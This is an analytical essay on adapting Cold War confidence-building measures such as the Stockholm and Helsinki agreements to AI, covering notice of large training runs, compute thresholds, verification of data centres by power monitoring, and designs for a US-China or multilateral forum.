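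The institute has published two versions, which differ over what happens if the reviewers do nothing. In the text on the website If Anyone Builds It, a run counts as approved if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can give notice that it needs longer. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a run may start only after both the American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre have agreed in writing. Under the Stockholm measures, a state that had given notice on time could hold its exercise even if its neighbours objected.

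Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Only four set a threshold, and they would prohibit runs at points ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. All four are arms limits, as the CFE Treaty was. The closest thing to a confidence-building measure is in an appendix by Scher and colleagues, which describes stages by which governments might reach the treaty the group proposes. At the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs above an agreed threshold. Each year they would also exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems and the locations and capacities of their data centres. The appendix presents this as one possible path and gives no notice period.

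### Lists that leave out training

Diplomats and researchers have been listing confidence-building measures for AI for several years, and most of their suggestions concern finished systems. OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on the subject in 2023. According to Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the participants suggested six kinds of measure:

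- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits
- labels that show where AI-generated content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to make models misbehave
- sharing data and tests

The workshop record suggests why notice of training runs is missing. Shoker and colleagues observe that states dislike agreements that expose their capabilities, whereas companies will often publish safety research because it reveals little about how to build a stronger model.

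*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, by Puscas, sets out ten measures that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, drew up and discussed with government delegates in May 2024. They include talks between armed forces on doctrine, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and a UN expert group, but none covers training runs. Delegates scored each measure from 1 to 4 for how acceptable it was and how much good it would do. Encouraging states to write national AI strategies scored above 3 on both, probably in part because it requires so little of them. Some delegates worried that AI has no agreed definition. Others replied that states had developed measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is.

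*The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) discusses the European rules directly but covers only AI built into weapons such as tanks and aircraft. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, thinks states will not open their software to each other because that would expose weaknesses and because nobody can test it reliably anyway. He recommends borrowing the less intrusive chapters of the Vienna Document, on exchanging defence plans, explaining hazardous incidents and demonstrating new types of equipment. If a state sends drones with AI navigation to its border, he argues, its neighbour will care more about why they are there than about how well the software works.

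Miotto's distinction between hardware and software is also useful for training runs. A government could disclose how many chips a run will use, for how long, and where they are, without revealing the code.

### Six Stockholm devices

The table gives the nearest equivalent for each of the main Stockholm measures. Entries marked "extrapolated" in the last column apply the Stockholm rule directly and do not come from a published proposal.

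| Stockholm device | What it did | Equivalent for training runs | Origin of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Separated activities worth announcing from routine ones | A total in FLOP | EU law and several draft treaties |
| 42 days' notice | Told neighbours which concentrations to expect | Notice of a run's size, dates, site and purpose | Scher and colleagues, with no fixed period; the 42 days are extrapolated |
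| Annual calendar | Fixed plans before a crisis could arise | A yearly list of planned runs | Extrapolated |
| Observers | Let others see that an exercise matched its notice | Foreign specialists at the data centre, or at the finished model's first tests | Inspectors on site from Scher and colleagues; observers at tests extrapolated |
| Up to three inspections a year | Settled suspicions within days | Inspections of suspected data centres | Scher and colleagues, up to 20 a year in each state |
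| No exercise above 40,000 troops outside the calendar | Made a sudden large concentration a breach | No run above a second, higher threshold unless the yearly list includes it | Extrapolated |

The notification threshold needs a more detailed definition than it did in 1986. Armies broadly agree on what a soldier is, but a chip can do less precise arithmetic much faster, so a company could lower its total number of operations by changing how it counts them. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. They also count later adjustments to a model as training, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

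The calendar would probably be the hardest measure to apply to training runs. General staffs plan exercises a year or more ahead, while AI companies change their plans when an experiment fails or a competitor releases something better. A company that had to list its runs every November would list every run it might want, and other governments would learn very little from a calendar full of runs that never happen. Data centres are easier to forecast because companies order the land, power lines and chips long in advance. Scher and colleagues propose that each state submit a register of its chip clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer. A calendar of new capacity, built on such a register, seems more useful than a calendar of runs.

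Observers would have much less to look at. A Western officer at a Warsaw Pact exercise could count tanks through binoculars, but a hall full of chips looks the same whether they are training a model or running a finished one to answer users' requests. The code and data that would show which they are doing are what companies guard most closely. Miotto expects states to find even ordinary military observation too intrusive where AI is concerned. Foreign specialists might learn more by attending a finished model's first safety tests, and in November Bessent expected the US-China talks to cover testing methods.

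Scher and colleagues propose twenty inspections a year, compared with three under the Stockholm Document, but the right to inspect would be weaker because an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either government could block an inspection of its own data centres. The Stockholm Document gave no state such a veto. Once the council approved an inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. In that time, an operator could replace a training run with harmless work but could not remove a building full of chips. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the chips exist, but to learn what the chips had been used for, they would need records that the operator could not alter.

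The limit on unannounced activity would face the same pressure for exceptions that produced the rule on alert exercises. A company whose competitor had just made a breakthrough would call its own run urgent, and its government might well agree. Developers can also keep training a released model for months, so the rule would have to define when further training counts as a new run.

### A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

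Suppose a company plans a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 200,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume they average 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations per second, and the run takes 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days.

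| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 42 days before the start | Last day for notice under a Stockholm-style rule |
| 2 minutes after the start | The run passes 10^22 FLOP, above which both versions of the institute's treaty require a report |
| 3.5 hours | It passes 10^24 FLOP, where the treaty's ban begins |
| 35 hours | It passes 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold |
| 14.5 days | It passes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold of the revoked American order |
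| 72 days | The run ends |

Forty-two days' notice is more than half the length of this run, whereas it was about five times the length of an eight-day exercise. The ratio also depends on cluster size. With 400,000 chips, the company would finish in 36 days, which is shorter than the notice period. A fixed number of days therefore makes less sense for training than it did for armies, whose exercises did not get shorter as their equipment improved.

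Because the run is long, discovering it late does less harm. If another state's satellites or agents found an unannounced run two weeks after it started, inspectors who arrived 36 hours later would still have eight weeks to ask questions. Negotiators at Stockholm, by contrast, worried about an attacker who needed only three days to assemble a force.

A long notice period could be expensive for the company, though. Suppose it doesn't decide to train until the chips are ready, and then has to wait 42 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, the wait is worth about $400 million. The company would use some of that time for inference or smaller experiments, but it would still lobby for a shorter period.

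If the notice gives the number and type of chips, the dates and the expected total computation, any government can partly check it by multiplying the chips' speed by their number and the length of the run, then comparing the result with the declared total. A state that declared 200,000 chips for 72 days but a total of only 10^26 FLOP would be claiming to use 8 per cent of the chips' speed, and other governments could fairly ask how the remaining capacity was being used.

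### Checking declared sites

Researchers are fairly optimistic about monitoring data centres that a state has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime of resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check whether the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this regime technically sufficient but leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, any of which could prevent it.

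The newest results come from electricity meters. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times. A meter on the building's supply, outside the operator's control, could in principle detect the difference.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether power readings could reveal training runs in simulated data centres. When the operator did not try to hide, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. An operator using the best concealment they found escaped a full day's monitoring in about 13 per cent of cases. In small-scale training, the same concealment required 93 to 267 per cent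 more compute to produce an equally good model. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used 23.4 hours of real measurements of the current flowing to a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains most models. A detector that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the intervals containing prohibited training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method depends on an honest initial sample of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that sample, the detector can miss prohibited training without any sign of failure.

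Earlier methods that used the operator's own data also did well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites 95 per cent accuracy in recognising training, but on co-operative cloud systems, where nobody was trying to deceive the software. It also warns that AI training can look like climate simulations or financial modelling from power readings alone.

Verification is simpler under a notification rule than it would be under a treaty limit. The rule allows training, so inspectors mainly need to know when a run started, when it stopped and roughly how many chips it used, which a meter should be good at recording.

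### Finding undeclared sites

Undeclared data centres are the weak point. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find a site that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because it needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They say that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state works to hide them.

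Chip sales offer another check. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, an American research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is five times as many as the example run needs, though nobody suggests that one state holds them all.

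How much a hidden site matters depends on its size. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100-class chips would need almost four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 would need about 145 days. A government that could find every site above 10,000 chips would therefore miss very few large runs at today's scale, but one that could find only sites above 100,000 might miss a run of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study using open sources. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better.

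A notification rule also gives a state less reason to hide chips than a ban does. A state might spend billions of dollars on a secret data centre to escape a ban, but it would spend that much to avoid notifying others only if it valued the secrecy itself, for example because it wanted to surprise a rival.

### Compute and capability

Critics of compute thresholds point out that two runs that use the same amount of compute can produce very different models if one developer has better data or methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later, well below the EU's threshold. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by having it use more compute before it answers,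 which no training threshold covers.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would rather limit what a model can do, but a rule that applies before training has to use something the developer already knows, such as the size of the run.

Troop numbers were also an imperfect measure of threat. Thirteen thousand reservists were less of a threat than the same number of paratroopers, so the negotiators in Stockholm set a much lower threshold for landings and parachute drops. Biden's order similarly set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a pathogen. Governments could add such categories and lower the general threshold every year or two.

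The criticism is therefore a stronger objection to a ban than to a notification rule. A ban with too high a threshold leaves a dangerous model legal, while a notification rule with the same flaw causes other governments to miss one warning among several. They might still take the lack of a notice as reassurance, as critics of the 1975 measures feared they would.

### Split runs

A company could stay below a threshold by training in stages or by spreading one run over several data centres or cloud providers, as an army could divide its troops among several exercises.

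Training in stages is the easier problem, because the AI Act adds up all the compute that goes into a model, however many runs it takes. Scher and colleagues also treat chips in separate buildings as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task.

A training run spread over several providers is harder to detect, because each provider sees only its own part and somebody has to combine the parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software recognises training less accurately when the work is split among several providers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites an argument that investigators could still detect such a run if each provider could recognise training on its own machines.

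Four exercises of 12,000 troops could remain separate, but the parts of a divided training run have to end up as one model. They must therefore exchange data throughout, and somebody at the company must know the total. The data traffic can be measured, and employees might disclose the total. A foreign government still could not see the total directly and would depend on the authorities in the company's own country to collect the figures.

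### Companies and their secrets

In 1986, governments agreed to give notice of what their own armies would do. As Shoker and colleagues point out, most developers of advanced AI are private, so a government would be reporting on companies it does not run. If a company understated a training run, its government would unknowingly send a false notice, and the other side would have little reason to believe it was an honest mistake.

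The United States has used domestic law before to bind companies to international promises. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made American companies comply. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. For AI, an obvious first step is for companies to notify their own government of large training runs, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. Under the same proposal, regulators would later require a risk assessment before each run and perhaps approve it.

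Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, but how serious depends on what a notice contains. The institute's drafts would open training code and data to inspectors. Companies would strongly resist this, and foreign intelligence services would try to obtain both. A Stockholm-style notice would give only a training run's size, site, dates and general purpose. Competitors could still use it to guess when a new model would appear and how strong it might be, and investors might trade on it. A government could instead pass the details to its counterpart in confidence, as the OSCE states do with their yearly data on forces.

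Confidentiality can also defeat the purpose of notification. Under the text on If Anyone Builds It, the agency would keep reports of training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Companies would like that, but Beijing would learn nothing directly about American runs and would have to trust that the agency's silence meant it had found no violation. Scher and colleagues would instead share the information with both Washington and Beijing. This protects companies less, but it looks better for a confidence-building measure because governments need to see the notices to gain confidence from them.

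### A head start for the rival

The last objection is that giving notice might speed up the race it is meant to calm. In the example, 114 days pass between the notice and the end of the run. A rival with its data, code and an equal cluster ready could start the day the notice arrived and finish 42 days before the state that sent it. Even a rival that was not ready might cut its safety tests short to catch up.

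Military notices carried less of this risk. When an announced exercise ended, the troops went home and the balance between the armies was roughly unchanged. A training run produces a model that the other side may not be able to match, so notice of a run is partly a warning that the sender is about to pull ahead. States have never exchanged notices of training runs, so there is no record of how a rival would react.

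The opposite case is also plausible. The United States and China already watch each other's data centres and chip purchases, and a government that sees an unexplained new cluster will probably assume it is for something large. Notice would sometimes show that the guess was too high. A rival already training as fast as its chips allowed could not speed up much in response. If Chinese companies are as short of advanced chips as Bessent says, China may be fairly close to this position. The United States is further from it and could speed up more, so Beijing would have more to fear from giving notice than Washington would.

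Governments could reduce the head start by giving notice on the day a run begins. The rival would then lose the 42 days in which it could have started first, and inspectors would still have ten weeks to visit the site. But they would lose the chance to object before training started, which the institute's treaty depends on and the Stockholm rules never provided.

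## Proposals for a standing forum on advanced AI, and the objections

If governments exchanged notices of training runs, they would need a forum where they could ask about missing notices. The CSCE states raised such questions at their review meetings and later at the weekly council in Vienna. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for such a forum on advanced AI. The closest thing is Erica Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026), which treats the US-China talks as confidence-building measures and calls the Final Act a "paradigmatic example" of one. It focuses more on the measures than on the conference that produced them.

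Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, said in Bruges on 26 October 2026 that the 1975 accords had worked, but that the OSCE had been too weak to prevent Russia's attacks on Georgia and Ukraine, according to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Stubb* (2026). He might have connected this to AI, since he had helped to launch an international appeal on AI five weeks earlier, but he was talking about Europe.

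The idea of a Helsinki-style forum for AI is therefore pieced together from the CSCE's own rules and from proposals made for other purposes.

### Who would have a seat

A forum of the United States, China and the European Union would cover most AI computing capacity. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in the Korea Times, puts the EU's share at about 5 per cent, third after the other two. Such a forum would include nearly everyone with large training runs to announce, but it would leave out most of the countries that an AI accident could harm. The CSCE admitted small states partly because a war between the alliances would have crossed their territory.

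*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, suggests a compromise in which every region has representatives but the leading AI states keep permanent seats or extra voting power. This would abandon the "full equality" of the CSCE's rules, which gave Malta the power to delay a summit.

Another possibility is to give the two groups different rights. States with very large data centres would exchange notices of training runs. The other states could attend the reviews and question those states, but could not block the exchange. Small states would keep the most useful thing the CSCE gave them, the right to ask another government in public why it had broken a promise.

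Taiwan's participation would be a problem under any of these arrangements. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but Beijing claims it as part of China and would not accept it as an equal participant. The CSCE could include both German states because they had signed a treaty with each other before the conference opened.

### Three baskets for AI

The table constructs three baskets from subjects that the two governments already dispute or discuss.

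| Basket | Possible contents | Who would concede more | Could the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | No AI decisions on nuclear weapons; a shared definition of human control; a military hotline | Both, about equally | Hardly |
| Safety | Notice of large training runs, incident reports, methods of testing models | China on notices, the United States on testing methods | Partly, from power use and from visits |
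| Access | Advanced chips, remote computing, rare earths | The United States on chips, China on rare earths | Yes, from trade records |

The military basket follows proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Jiang wants a common definition of "meaningful human control" so that the US and China cannot use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. Roughly the same problem arose in 1975, when governments agreed to the words "human rights" but meant different things by them. Neither the US nor China has endorsed the proposals.

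Linkage would matter most in the Access basket, because China wants chips and the United States wants assurances about safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to slow Chinese developers undercut a global framework for AI safety, and trading chips for such assurances might ease that conflict.

Several American analysts think it would be a mistake to loosen chip controls in exchange for more Chinese work on AI safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the United States should walk away if that exchange is all Chinese officials want. He thinks a government that takes up AI safety as a half-hearted concession will fail, because making AI safe is a long research effort. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) also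 rejects a package deal, arguing that risks to human survival should not be traded against other issues. It adds that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China.

Sheehan is right about research, because a government can't make another government curious by offering concessions. But his objection is much weaker for things an official either does or does not do, such as sending a notice, reporting an incident or letting inspectors into a building. Soviet officials accepted the rules on family visits as a concession, and some families still got visas. A safety basket would do best to contain only promises of this kind and leave research to scientists who want to do it.

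The West gave its half of the 1975 exchange at once and then waited for the other half. Under a chip basket, the United States could avoid this by delivering in instalments. Suppose, with invented figures, that it licensed 200,000 chips a year in four lots of 50,000, with a review before each. If China stopped reporting incidents after the second lot, it would keep the 100,000 chips it had received, but the United States could withhold the rest.

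None of this is likely soon, since Washington was still tightening its chip limits in November.

### Decisions when nobody agrees

In a forum of two states, the consensus rule gives each a veto, and consensus minus one is meaningless because it would leave one state deciding alone. The more useful choice is what happens when the two don't agree. In the OSCE, missions expire and the chair falls vacant unless every state agrees to extend or fill them. An AI forum could reverse this, so that members must keep submitting notices, meetings take place as scheduled and the budget rises with inflation unless all members agree to a change.

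The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule since 1995, adopting the rulings of its dispute panels unless every member objects, including the winner. But it still appointed the judges of its appeals body by ordinary consensus, which let the United States block new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the body was left with too few judges to hear appeals. An AI forum would need automatic rules for its staff and its chair as well as its meetings. The chair could rotate in alphabetical order, as the chairs of the CSCE's committees did.

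A state could still leave or stop sending notices, as Russia did under the CFE Treaty, but it would have to do so openly.

### Finland, Norway and other brokers

On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed an appeal led by Finland and Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such meetings would resemble the emergency meetings in the Vienna Document, but the trigger would be a new ability in an AI model instead of a troop movement.

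The United States and China did not sign the appeal. It does not ask anyone to slow or stop development, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, which relays an interview with Politico. Stubb told Politico that he would like the UN to have a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. But he wanted to keep other options open in case people rejected the idea merely because of its link with the UN. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, thought the G7 or Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would be more focused.

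Finland is a less obvious broker than it was in 1973 because it joined NATO in 2023. Norway was a founding member of the alliance. Singapore, which also signed, trades heavily with both sides and belongs to neither side's alliances. Switzerland has not signed, but it hosted the first official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.

Hosting talks is easier than drafting an agreement. The neutral states earned their influence at Madrid by writing a draft that both sides could use two years later. A broker on AI would need people who understand training runs well enough to write such a text. Unofficial groups may be better placed to do this than foreign ministries. Sisson and Jiang belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, through several breakdowns in official relations.

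### Companies and their employees

Soviet officers knew more about their exercises than any diplomat, but they worked for a signatory state, whereas most of the engineers behind large training runs work for private companies. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposes in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* that companies advise the US and Chinese governments but that only the governments make commitments, so that commercial interests do not take over the talks. A survey for the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) supports his caution. It found especially little trust in the private sector, even though companies have the expertise and control the models.

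On 9 November, governments, researchers and several leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to an Agence France-Presse report cited in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they have no common benchmark. A forum could usefully ask them to agree on one.

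Employees might matter more than executives. Engineers who saw their company understate a training run could report it publicly, as the Moscow Helsinki Group did with Soviet violations of the Helsinki Accords, but only if their government had published its promises and the law protected them when they spoke.

### How often to review

The first CSCE review opened in October 1977, 26 months after the leaders signed the Final Act. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs. At that rate, a compute threshold would be out of date by a factor of about eleven after 26 months.

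Bishop suggests meetings every three months in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland. Bessent and He Lifeng would attend at least two a year, and working groups would continue in between. The Chinese delegation would include the army and the state security ministry, because civilian regulators could not discuss the most serious risks. Bishop doubts the politics will allow any of this. He also says he wrote the proposal with an AI model, Astra, because he thinks AI should have a say in a dialogue about AI.

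Meeting every three months looks about right for discussing incidents and thresholds, but three months is too short to judge whether a government has kept a broader promise. Officials who must report progress every quarter also tend to claim some even when there has been little. The forum could hold quarterly technical meetings on incidents and thresholds, and one public review a year of the broader promises.

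### A forum for all or a US-China track

Supporters of a forum for every state make a good argument that countries with no AI industry also bear the risk, since an AI agent may break into a hospital network in one of them. In their guidance for the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Camelli and de Mooij want the UN dialogue to produce one framework with annexes that governments can negotiate and carry out. One part would establish a common way of evaluating the most capable models, and another would tie governance to fair access to the technology, so that poorer countries get something for accepting the rules. This is linkage again, perhaps in its strongest form, since most countries want access much more than they want restrictions. However, the UN dialogue has no power to negotiate, and the country with most of the chips sends officials of modest rank.

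The case for starting with the United States and China is that two governments can agree on a draft faster than 193 can, and these two control about 90 per cent of the computing power. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* listed options for the two countries, including a leaders' summit that covered AI, which has since taken place. CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests beginning with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, because both governments fear them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent meetings of government technical experts and postponing red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

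The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Lonergan also mentions, is a precedent for such a track. American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review near-collisions between their ships, and they kept meeting through the worst years of the early 1980s without needing neutral brokers or Helsinki-style baskets.

The US-China AI talks have not lasted as well. After the leaders announced them in November 2023, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that they could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". The governments met once, in Geneva, and the official talks then lapsed for two years. The CSCE states usually set the date of the next meeting before they closed the current one, and the neutral states pressed them to do so. Talks between two states have no third party with a stake in the next meeting.

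### Parallel work, a treaty or an American-led body

Sheehan doubts that binding agreements are possible now and thinks the most important decisions will be made within each country. Under his alternative, "AI safety in parallel", the American and Chinese governments would each make their own AI safer out of self-interest, and would share information about threats, testing methods and their experience of regulation. For example, he thinks a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Americans could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models without copying its censorship.

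Sheehan's approach does not depend on trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, their American counterparts cannot simply believe them, but after several hours of technical questions the Americans can usually tell whether the Chinese officials have thought about it. Sheehan describes this as confidence in the other side's understanding, not in its intentions. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that parallel work may not be enough.

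Whether it does depends on how far each state's own interests lead it to make its AI safe. A government has a strong reason to prevent a model from attacking its own hospitals. It has less reason to slow a project whose benefits it would keep and whose risks the whole world would share. To slow such a project, it needs some assurance that its rival will slow down too.

Advocates of a treaty argue that a forum that builds confidence gradually may run out of time if, as Scher and colleagues believe, building superintelligence too early could kill everyone. Haydn Belfield, a British researcher, proposes an international agency to check that national regulation meets common standards, and an agreement that would deny advanced chips to states without a certified regulatory system. Access to chips would then depend on safety under a standing rule, so no one would have to bargain over it each year.

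The nuclear precedent is mixed. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature, so the agency predates the main limits it now checks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that most analyses stress how far AI differs from nuclear technology, and that a patchwork of overlapping institutions may emerge. For agreements that states cannot verify, the review draws on other parts of nuclear history, including norms, confidence-building measures and communities of experts.

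In May 2026 Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said the company would support a world body on AI led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he compared it to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. A major advantage of this plan is that the institutes already have testing staff. Lehane also thought the United States should use its lead while it had one.

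White House officials had earlier rejected global governance of AI. China would probably object to the forum's proposed leadership, since Xi said in July that no country should place its security above that of others. Western governments rejected Molotov's proposed 1954 treaty, which would have made the United States only an observer. The later Helsinki conference worked partly because all the states took part as equals.

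### Where the analogy breaks

The Helsinki negotiations began after most of Europe's territorial questions were closed, and the line between the two blocs had hardly moved since the late 1940s. The two sides could negotiate wording about borders because neither expected to move them soon. Competition in AI is not settled in this way. American limits on chip exports change several times a year, Chinese firms are trying to make them irrelevant, and nobody knows which company will lead next summer.

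The two alliances were also roughly balanced militarily. Each could ruin the other, which is the premise of common security. The United States now has about five times China's computing capacity, and the side that is ahead has less reason to accept rules that bind both equally. If Bessent is right that Chinese firms are many years behind in making chips, the gap could last. But a state that is ahead does sometimes accept limits. In 1990 the Soviet Union gave up a large numerical advantage in tanks to get the CFE Treaty, though Gorbachev had other reasons to want limits.

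A trained model is a file that can be copied and, unlike an army, cannot be seen. This is why David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, opposes agreements with Beijing. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, contrasting AI with the Cold War (Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026)). His point is strong against a limit on what models may do, but overstated for large training runs, which need buildings and power stations that satellites can see. He is also wrong about the early Cold War forum, because the Final Act had no verification for its first eleven years.

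Those eleven years raise a more serious objection. The diplomats took 32 months to get from the first preparatory talks to the Final Act, and inspections began only in 1987. Few people working on AI expect to have that long before the systems change radically.

### Regular meetings when trust is low

Supporters reply that governments can meet without trusting each other, and that regular meetings are most valuable when trust is lacking. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, makes this case for Washington and Beijing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in January in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that neither country could safely race ahead without engaging the other. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might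 be nearly impossible, but that the leaders only had to acknowledge that both countries faced risks.

A simple model shows when this could be right. Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If a government puts the chance that the other will hold back at *p*, it expects 4*p* from holding back and *p* + 2 from racing, so holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. Meetings, notices and visits can change a government's choice by raising its estimate of *p* from, say, one-half to three-quarters.

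Now suppose that racing while the other side holds back is worth 5. The expected value of racing is then 3*p* + 2, where *p* is the probability that the other side holds back. This is more than 4*p*, the expected value of holding back, for any possible *p*. Talking doesn't help in this case, and only a change in the payoffs would, for example through chips or sanctions.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which fits the first set of figures. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Lonergan quotes, fits the second. The two positions differ on what winning would bring. If the winner might lose control of its own system, racing alone is worth much less than it seems.

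### Helsinki in East Asia

Several governments have tried to bring the Helsinki model to East Asia, where trust was low, borders were in dispute and one power was much stronger at sea than the rest. In Vladivostok in July 1986, Gorbachev proposed a Pacific conference modelled on Helsinki. In 1990 the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, suggested a Conference on Security and Co-operation in Asia, and his Canadian counterpart, Joe Clark, proposed a security dialogue for the North Pacific. Washington was cool to the idea because it preferred its separate alliances with Japan, South Korea and others and did not want to discuss limits on its navy.

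The Southeast Asian states set up a looser body in 1994, the ASEAN Regional Forum. The United States, China, Russia and Japan take part, and North Korea joined in 2000. The members planned to move from confidence-building to preventive diplomacy and eventually to handling conflicts. More than thirty years later, they have hardly got past the first stage. They hold yearly meetings and disaster-relief exercises, but no state has to announce its manoeuvres or admit inspectors.

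The Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, which began in 2003, used linkage. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut its reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and diplomatic concessions, and the six governments created a working group on a permanent security mechanism for the region. The talks stalled in December 2008 over how to verify North Korea's nuclear declaration. North Korea left the talks the following April, after the UN Security Council condemned its rocket launch.

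Park Geun-hye, South Korea's president from 2013, tried the opposite order. Her initiative, inspired by Helsinki, began with nuclear safety, the environment and disaster relief, in the hope that co-operation would spread to harder subjects. North Korea stayed out, and the initiative did not survive her removal from office in 2017.

These attempts only modestly support the argument for regular meetings. The ASEAN forum shows that rivals will keep attending meetings that require little of them, but thirty years of meetings did not lead them to accept more commitments. The Six-Party Talks got a reactor shut down within four years because each side had something the other wanted, then broke down when the parties could not agree on inspections. A US-China dialogue that excluded chips and postponed verification would resemble the ASEAN forum more than the CSCE.

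East Asia also lacked a government that wanted the forum badly enough to make major concessions for it. Brezhnev wanted his summit so much that he accepted provisions on families, newspapers and human rights that his police feared. Neither Trump nor Xi has yet offered comparable concessions for a forum on AI.
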